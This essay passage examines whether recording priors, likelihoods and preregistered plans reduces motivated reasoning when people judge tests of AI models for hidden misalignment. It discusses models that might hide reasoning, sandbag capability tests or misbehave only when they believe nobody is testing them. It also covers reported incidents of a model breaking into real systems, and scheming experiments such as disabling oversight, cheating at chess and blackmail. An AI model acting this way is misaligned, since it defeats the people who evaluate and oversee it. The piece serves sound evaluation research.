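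Tests can provide some support for Claim 1, since hiding depends partly on ability. Testers can ask a model to reason without revealing its thoughts, or to do something forbidden without attracting attention, and see whether it succeeds. If an aligned and a misaligned model from the same training would be equally good at this, the result applies to both. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about measuring abilities when people know what success would look like. But Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and underperform.

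To get out of this circle, one has to argue from weaker models, which almost certainly couldn't hide much, and assume that the next model isn't very different. This is reasonable when each model is only a little more capable than the last. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument. A reviewer who thinks such changes are common will give the record of earlier models much less weight, and clean tests of the new model won't settle the disagreement.

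The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Mowshowitz points out that the narrow context that triggers the misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Suppose the reviewer's 20% consists of 5% for pervasive misalignment and 15% for this kind of context-dependent misalignment. The probability of a clean record is 0.95 for a harmless model, 0.05 for a pervasively misaligned one, and 0.90 for a context-dependent one. After a clean record, the probability of pervasive misalignment falls to about 0.3%, low enough to call very unlikely. But the total falls only to about 15%, because the probability of context-dependent misalignment barely changes. Anthropic makes a separate and less confident claim about context-dependent misalignment, judging the expected harm to be "low".

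A clean record also depends on how thoroughly the company looked. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a group of transcripts it had missed. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. The wider search deserves much more weight than the first. But the company took seven months to find one of the incidents, even though these models had made no effort to conceal what they were doing.

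Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its argument alone implied "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. If Anthropic thought in February that such incidents were fairly likely, its February rating should already have reflected much of the worry they would cause. If it thought them very unlikely, a larger change might have been appropriate. Outsiders can't tell which it thought, because it had published neither a probability for the incidents nor a forecast of how they would change its mind.

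## Whether recording priors reduces motivated reasoning

If Anthropic had published a forecast of how serious incidents would change its risk rating, outsiders could have checked whether it kept to the forecast. It is less clear that the forecasters would have judged the incidents more fairly. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by its strength. Advocates of recording priors hope the practice will restrain motivated reasoning, because someone who has written "20%" can't later claim to have seen no danger.

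The most closely related experiments suggest that writing down a prior does little by itself to reduce motivated reasoning. People seem to become fairer when they also write down how they will judge the evidence, but even then the benefit is narrow.

### Why a fair reasoner also doubts surprising results

Researchers can test for motivated reasoning by showing people the same study with different results and checking whether they rate its methods differently. Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical views.

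*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found the same pattern among advanced science students and practising scientists. The scientists were parapsychologists and sceptics, who each rated a made-up report of an experiment on extrasensory perception. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), 38% of the 195 parapsychologists and 30% of the 131 sceptics Koehler wrote to replied. Both groups rated reports they agreed with more highly. The sceptics did so slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

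These results look damning, but a perfectly fair person would do something similar. Imagine that the developer and the reviewer both give a new test a 70% chance of being sound. A sound test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one is no better than tossing a coin. After seeing a result, each should revise their opinion of the test:

P(sound | result) = 0.7 × P(result | sound) / [0.7 × P(result | sound) + 0.3 × 0.5]

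The developer puts the chance of danger at 1%, so by that estimate a sound test would raise an alarm with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 11%. An unsound test would do so half the time, so an alarm gives the developer reason to suspect the test.

| Prior probability of danger | Chance that the test is sound, after a clean result | Chance that the test is sound, after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
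| 1% (developer) | 81% | 34% |
| 20% (reviewer) | 78% | 55% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |

The developer's opinion of the test depends heavily on its result, even though the calculation doesn't include the developer's preferences. Only someone with a 50% prior would rate the test the same after either result.

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that much of the research on political bias can't separate the effect of what readers want to be true from the effect of what they already believed. Changing a study's result changes both whether readers welcome it and whether it fits their prior beliefs. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* goes further and argues that clear violations of Bayesian updating are rare.

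This makes even a large body of evidence hard to interpret. The meta-analysis *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) found an average partisan bias of r = 0.245, with almost no difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The pattern is robust, but nobody knows how much of it comes from wishes and how much from prior beliefs.

AI companies face the same ambiguity. When a developer's staff blame an alarm on a faulty test, outsiders can't tell whether the staff are protecting a release or applying a low prior. A record made before the test could help them tell, depending on what it contains.

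### What to write down before a test

A panel member can record a prior, the likelihoods, a plan for analysing the data, and a rule for acting on the result, each of which makes a different kind of motivated reasoning harder.

| Recorded before the test | Evasion it can expose | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Claiming to have expected the result all along | Dismissing the test because of its result |
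| Likelihoods | Calling the test weak only after an unwelcome result | Choosing convenient likelihoods in advance |
| Analysis plan | Trying many analyses and reporting the best | Following a bad plan faithfully |
| Decision rule | Moving the threshold after seeing the score | Setting an easy threshold at the start |

A recorded prior works best against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. Before Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to the outcomes that occurred. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) blame this bias for scientists' habit of mistaking after-the-fact explanations for predictions. An engineer who comes to believe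 she always expected an alarm will see no reason to revise her other beliefs.

Recorded likelihoods matter more when someone dismisses a result. In the example of the sensitive test, the developer accepts beforehand that an alarm is 14 times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. An alarm should therefore move the developer from 1% to 12%. If the developer moves only to 2%, anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio behind that answer:

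implied likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds = 0.0204 / 0.0101 ≈ 2

The developer has treated the sensitive test as if it were the insensitive one. This doesn't prove bias, because the developer may have found a real fault in the test after the alarm. But people who dislike a result have more reason to look for faults in it. The simplest precaution is to have someone check the test for faults before anyone knows the result.

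An analysis plan protects against selective reporting, which neither the prior nor the likelihoods can fix. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of the sensitive test and reports only that one of them raised an alarm. If the versions are independent, a dangerous model would almost certainly set off at least one alarm, but a harmless model would do so with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, rather than the 14 for a single test. A reviewer who started at 20% should move to 28%, but one who doesn't know about the other 19 versions will move to 78%.

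A developer can use the same trick more easily. Almost any model, dangerous or not, would give at least one clean result in 20 tries, so reporting only that result gives almost no evidence that the model is safe.

Decision rules fix what people will do. For instance, a rule about whom to contact after the survey of 16 Anthropic employees could have stopped the company from following up only with those who gave alarming answers. Moral caution also belongs in these rules. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found that people can notice when moral concerns bias their own reasoning and approve of it. A reviewer may feel justified in inflating the probability of a danger because missing one would be terrible. But the decision rule already accounts for how bad a mistake would be, so inflating the probability counts the same concern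 twice.

### Committing to a belief or to a standard

Stating a belief beforehand doesn't stop people from judging a study by its result. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people what they thought a study would find before they read about it. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its methods more highly, and found its result more obvious and more important, than those whose belief it contradicted. Because everyone stated a belief, the experiment can't show whether doing so made this effect smaller or larger.

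The results are better when people commit to a forecast of something they will soon observe. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, had people do a hard anagram task. Some predicted their performance beforehand, and others reported afterward what they would have predicted. The predictions reported afterward were closer to the actual scores, as hindsight bias would suggest. The people who had committed to a prediction changed their beliefs about their verbal ability more, apparently because the gap between their predictions and their scores was larger.

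In a final study, Ebersole asked people to evaluate research on whether children do better in home care or day care. One study had assigned children at random, and another had statistically matched similar children. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned the results. The other participants favoured the method whose results agreed with their beliefs. Among those who judged the methods first, the link between beliefs and ratings disappeared, and they updated their beliefs more.

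This is the most encouraging evidence for writing things down, but a later reanalysis of the same data complicates it. The researchers looked at people who believed that home care was better but used day care or planned to, and who presumably hoped to learn that day care was harmless. These people still judged the studies by what they believed, not by what they hoped. The commitment had therefore removed an effect of prior beliefs rather than of hopes. Some of that effect may even have been reasonable doubt, like the developer's in the table above.

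An earlier experiment came closer to showing that commitment can reduce motivated reasoning. In the experiment, published in 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked each participant to evaluate one applicant for police chief, who was either a man or a woman and either streetwise or well educated. Participants tended to treat a quality as more important to the job when a male applicant had it. The discrimination disappeared when they had to commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

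However, when researchers repeated the basic experiment years later with many more people, male participants favoured female applicants. The researchers didn't retest the commitment, so the evidence for its benefit still comes from the original small study, though the idea is sensible. The participants in 2005 had committed to a standard for judging candidates, which is more like agreeing on a test's likelihoods than stating a prior.

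### Promising to change one's mind

The closest direct test is a survey experiment in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024). Lilley and Wheaton asked participants to predict how much they would update, instead of deciding how much they should. This avoids the main difficulty raised by Tappin and colleagues, because a fair-minded person with a strong prior can predict their own scepticism.

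In the experiment, 2,000 Americans each considered five of nine issues, such as climate change and taxes on the rich. For each issue, they first guessed a figure, such as how many of the past 20 years were among the hottest on record. A control group then gave their opinion on a related question, such as whether the government should take strong action on climate change. A second group learned the true figure before giving their opinion. A third group said what their opinion would be for each of three possible figures, one of which was the true one.

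The third group presented themselves as open-minded, giving answers about the true value that differed clearly from the control group's opinions. But the opinions of people who had actually learned the fact were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The failure to update came mostly from facts that didn't suit the participant's politics. For Republicans, one such fact was the number of hot years. For Democrats, one was the share of people killed by police who were black (26.4%), which they had guessed was far higher.

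At the end of the survey, the third group learned the true figures and gave their real opinions. On the question they had answered hypothetically, they came much closer to responding as they had said they would. But they showed as much motivated reasoning as ever on a closely related question. For example, people who had said how a fact would change their view on whether climate change is happening were no fairer in judging whether the government should act on it. A week later, much of the benefit had disappeared even for the original question.

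Another possible explanation is that seeing three different values in a row encouraged people to give three different answers, which would exaggerate how far they expected to move. That would not easily explain why the failures were concentrated among unwelcome facts, so motivated reasoning probably contributed. The survey also concerned political opinions, many of which have no correct answer, whereas the question of whether a model has a hidden goal does. Specialists may also care more about their reputation for accuracy than survey participants do.

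If the result carries over, a panel can't rely on one general question to make its members fair about everything else. A reviewer who has said how an alarm would change her estimate that the model has a hidden goal should also say how it would change her view on releasing the model. The panel should show her those answers again when the evaluation result arrives, since promises seem to lose their effect within days.

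However, the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann found in a 2018 paper that people who had committed to an estimate tended to neglect useful information that arrived later. People like to appear consistent, so they defend a number they have already given. The desire to appear consistent may also explain why Lilley and Wheaton's participants kept their promises on the exact question. Whether it makes people more or less fair depends on what they have promised. Saying "I think the risk is 1%" gives someone a position to defend, while saying "I will move to 12% if there is an alarm" gives them a reason to change their estimate.

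Active Site's plan to collect the forecasters' reactions before its laboratory trial was therefore better than asking only for their priors.

### What preregistration has done for science

Preregistration means recording hypotheses, predictions or analysis plans, with a date, before the results are known. Scientists have tried it on a far larger scale than anyone has tried recording priors. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of published experimental economics papers with a preregistration grew from seven in 2017 to 190 in 2023.

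In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large clinical trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, when investigators had to register that measure in advance.

Ordinary care for heart disease had also improved by around 2000, among other changes, which left less room for a new treatment to help. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, their investigators could have presented that measure as the main one, and the success rate would have looked much as it did before.

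In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues made a similar comparison in psychology using registered reports, which a journal accepts on the strength of the plan before the researchers have any results. The first hypothesis received support in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. But the format stops journals from rejecting disappointing results as well as stopping researchers from changing their analysis. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, particularly when they are repeating someone else's study.

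A registration achieves little if nobody reads it. In 2023, a team that included leading advocates of preregistration reported that findings produced with careful methods, including preregistration, held up in 86% of replications. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. Among other problems, the team had incorrectly stated that they preregistered the analyses behind the headline claim. Critics compared the paper with the project's old records and discovered that the project had originally set out to study whether effects shrink when researchers repeat an experiment.

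In a survey of 519 experimental economists by Imai and colleagues, 70% said they check the registration at least some of the time when reviewing a paper. Respondents also found preregistered results more credible, and one of their main reasons for registering their own studies was to signal credibility. Most thought researchers could depart from their plans as much as they liked if they documented and explained the changes. This is reasonable for researchers who meet unforeseen problems, but it means that readers can infer very little from the word "preregistered" unless they have read both the registration and the paper.

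Nearly all of this evidence concerns registered plans rather than recorded priors. The heart investigators didn't have to state how likely they thought a benefit was, and registration may not have made any of them think more fairly. Registration limits what biased people can do with their data, but it doesn't stop a reader from dismissing the result, which is the behaviour that recorded priors are supposed to change.

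### Forecasts and agreements between rivals

In a 2019 article in Science, Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed a practice closer to recording priors, in which social scientists routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before publishing them. They later opened a website for collecting these forecasts. If experts expected a large effect and the study found none, the null result is informative, and an editor has a reason to publish it. Readers also can't dismiss a surprising result as obvious once they see that most experts predicted something else.

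Even if no forecaster becomes less biased, the forecasts are worth collecting because they show other people how surprising a result is. AI companies could easily gain the same benefit, since an announcement that a model passed a test would appear beside outsiders' earlier forecasts.

In a 2023 article in the journal Neuron, Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed "Bayesian adversarial collaboration". They think ordinary adversarial collaborations too often aim for a decisive refutation. They would have each side turn its theory into a statistical model, then score the models by how well they predicted the data. The scores are likelihood ratios, so rivals can combine them across many modest studies without agreeing on a prior. They illustrated the method with worked examples but didn't test whether it makes opponents fairer.

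A large test of two theories of consciousness, published in Nature in 2025, shows why fixed predictions may not be enough. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system affect one another, and in humans it is located mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays an important role. Supporters of both theories helped write the predictions in advance, and neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

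The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as an image was visible. The second predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation, and they mostly didn't find the second burst.

Neither side gave up its theory. Each emphasised its successful predictions and offered reasons why the experiment might have missed the rest. The collaboration didn't calm the wider argument either. After the first results appeared in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

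The supporters may have reacted fairly. A failed prediction is strong evidence against a theory only if the prediction would rarely fail when the theory is true. A supporter might start 80% confident and think the predicted pattern had a 70% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.30/0.90, or one-third, so their confidence should fall to 57%. If they thought beforehand that the recordings had only a small chance of detecting the pattern, their confidence should hardly fall. The agreed plan stated what would count as a failure but not how much less confident anyone should become, and without that figure nobody can tell a reasonable defence of a theory from an excuse.

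### Ape language and scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, warns about motivated reasoning in AI safety by comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers who raised her treated her like their child, and another researcher called herself the "mother" of a gorilla named Koko. The ape-language researchers relied on impressive anecdotes and had no clear standard for what would count as language.

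The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast for ape language research and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for him in the African jungle. He then recorded every interaction and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

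Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then reported that it disabled an oversight mechanism. In another, models sometimes cheated at chess, especially when the researchers told them they couldn't win by normal play. A model with its own hidden goal might do these things, but so might a model following its instructions. In Bayesian terms, the researchers paid too little attention to how probable the behaviour was if the model wasn't scheming.

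Researchers who study scheming can reasonably reply that one well-documented case shows that a behaviour is possible, even if it is weak evidence of how often it happens. Warnings may also be worth publishing before the methods are perfect, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that early findings can be useful. Some later experiments have added controls, such as a version of the blackmail scenario in which nobody threatens to replace the model. Incentives can also favour scepticism, because AI companies have reasons to call an alarming result an artefact. Summerfield and colleagues themselves argue that the danger is serious enough to need better evidence.

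Recording priors probably would not have kept the ape language researchers from motivated reasoning. The people raising Washoe could have honestly written down a high probability that she would learn language, then interpreted every sign accordingly. Terrace changed his mind because he had complete recordings and a mundane alternative explanation to test against them. The other researchers would have benefited much more from stating that explanation in advance, and how often it would produce the same behaviour, than from recording a prior.

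*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form of preregistration for experiments on AI models. Rerunning such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can try a huge number of versions, and a published paper may mention only one. To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the pull towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported a strong shift towards the number, no shift, or a shift away from it. A researcher could even have chosen three models that agreed and presented this as proof that the finding was robust.

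Her template requires researchers to register the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding answers, and the main statistical test. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. The last requirement is particularly useful because a registered prompt may be the fifteenth attempt, chosen because it produced the behaviour. Readers who know the number of attempts can correct the likelihood ratio, as in the example of the 20 versions.

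The template suits a planned experiment better than an open-ended search for unknown dangers, because nobody can register a hypothesis they haven't thought of. Researchers can still explore if they label the results as exploratory and retest anything interesting. Adding each person's prior and likelihoods to the form would take a few minutes.

### Priors chosen for effect

A developer can also misreport its prior to influence outsiders who will read it. Suppose it privately puts the chance of danger at 1% but records 10%. Three clean results from the sensitive test would lower the recorded probability to about 0.35%. The developer could then announce that the tests had removed its serious doubts, even though it had little doubt to begin with.

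Scoring the developer's forecasts would barely discourage this. If someone's true belief is q and they report p, the expected Brier penalty rises by

(p − q)²

The developer expects an alarm with probability 5.65%, but the reported prior of 10% implies 11.5%. The squared difference is about 0.003, so even if the company paid $1,000 for each unit of penalty, the exaggeration would cost about $3.

Reviewers can also misreport their priors to shift the pooled figure. If a linear pool gives each side equal weight and the developer reports 1%, a reviewer who wants a pooled figure of 15% can report 29%. Each side may exaggerate because it expects the other to, and the recorded priors would then be bargaining positions rather than estimates.

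Likelihoods are easier to check than priors, which is another reason to trust recorded likelihoods more. A developer who says that only 10% of dangerous models would pass a test can check this by running the test on models in which someone else has planted dangerous behaviour. If 40% of them pass, the claim looks weak, although dangerous behaviour that arises naturally might differ from the planted kind.

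Selective disclosure is harder to catch. A company can collect priors from several teams and publish only those from the team that looks best afterwards. Sealing the answers doesn't prevent this by itself, because a hash shows that a file existed on a certain date but not that it was the only one. Someone could seal one forecast of an alarm and another of a clean result, then open whichever turned out to be right. To prevent this, an outsider can keep a numbered public list of every sealed file and open them all on a fixed date.

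Full disclosure, however, gives an employee who would otherwise record 20% a strong reason to write something lower, because the figure might later appear in a lawsuit or on a front page. Publishing the figures without names would protect employees somewhat, though not in a team of five. A company might also decide that recording nothing is safest, which is a reason for a regulator or an agreement among companies to require every company to record priors.

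### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these studies asked people to record priors about an AI model and then measured whether they judged a test of it more fairly. Such a study would be fairly inexpensive. To address the objection by Tappin and colleagues, researchers would mainly need to assign motives at random, so that people with different motives start with the same beliefs on average.

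In a bargaining experiment in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a lawsuit, one as the injured motorcyclist and the other as the driver who had hit him. When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. People who already had a side read the same evidence in their own favour.

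For AI, each participant would judge eight language models from short files describing each model's training and a test result. Half the models would contain a planted dangerous behaviour, as in AuditBench, so the researchers would know which models had one. A random half of the participants would act as developers and earn a bonus for every model that a panel releases. The rest would act as reviewers and earn a bonus for every model the panel blocks. Everyone would also earn money for accuracy.

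The researchers would then divide the participants at random into three groups:

- people who read the whole file and give a probability at the end
- people who record a prior before they see the test result
- people who also record the likelihoods and how they will react to each possible result, and who see these answers again before giving a final probability

The best scale for comparing them is the logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule adds the same amount to everyone's log odds when they agree on the likelihood ratio. In each group, the effect of the motive is

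role gap = reviewers' average log odds − developers' average log odds

If recording helps, the gap should be smaller in the second or third group than in the first.

The experiment would need many people. A gap of 0.8 means that the reviewers' odds are about 2.2 times the developers'. Suppose recording halves it to 0.4, and participants' averages over the eight models have a standard deviation of 0.82. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each combination of role and group needs

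n = 2.8² × 4 × 0.82² / 0.4² ≈ 132

participants, or about 790 altogether. No company has that many people who review risks, so most participants would have to be students or engineers. A smaller version with real staff and reviewers could then check whether they behave in the same way.

A smaller gap would not be enough to show less motivated reasoning, because people might become attached to their first answers. The researchers should also compare each group's accuracy. For two of the eight models, they could reveal at the last moment that a programming error had made the test meaningless. A fair participant would return to the estimate they held before the test. If the people who recorded their reactions ignored the correction more often than the others, committing to those reactions would have made them less willing to change their minds, as Falk and Zimmermann's work suggests it might.

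The last part of the experiment would test for the limits that Lilley and Wheaton found. All participants would answer a related question they had not prepared for, such as whether the company could safely reduce its monitoring of the model, and answer all the questions again a week later. If only the third group became fairer, companies that ask only for a prior would need to collect a different number to reduce motivated reasoning.
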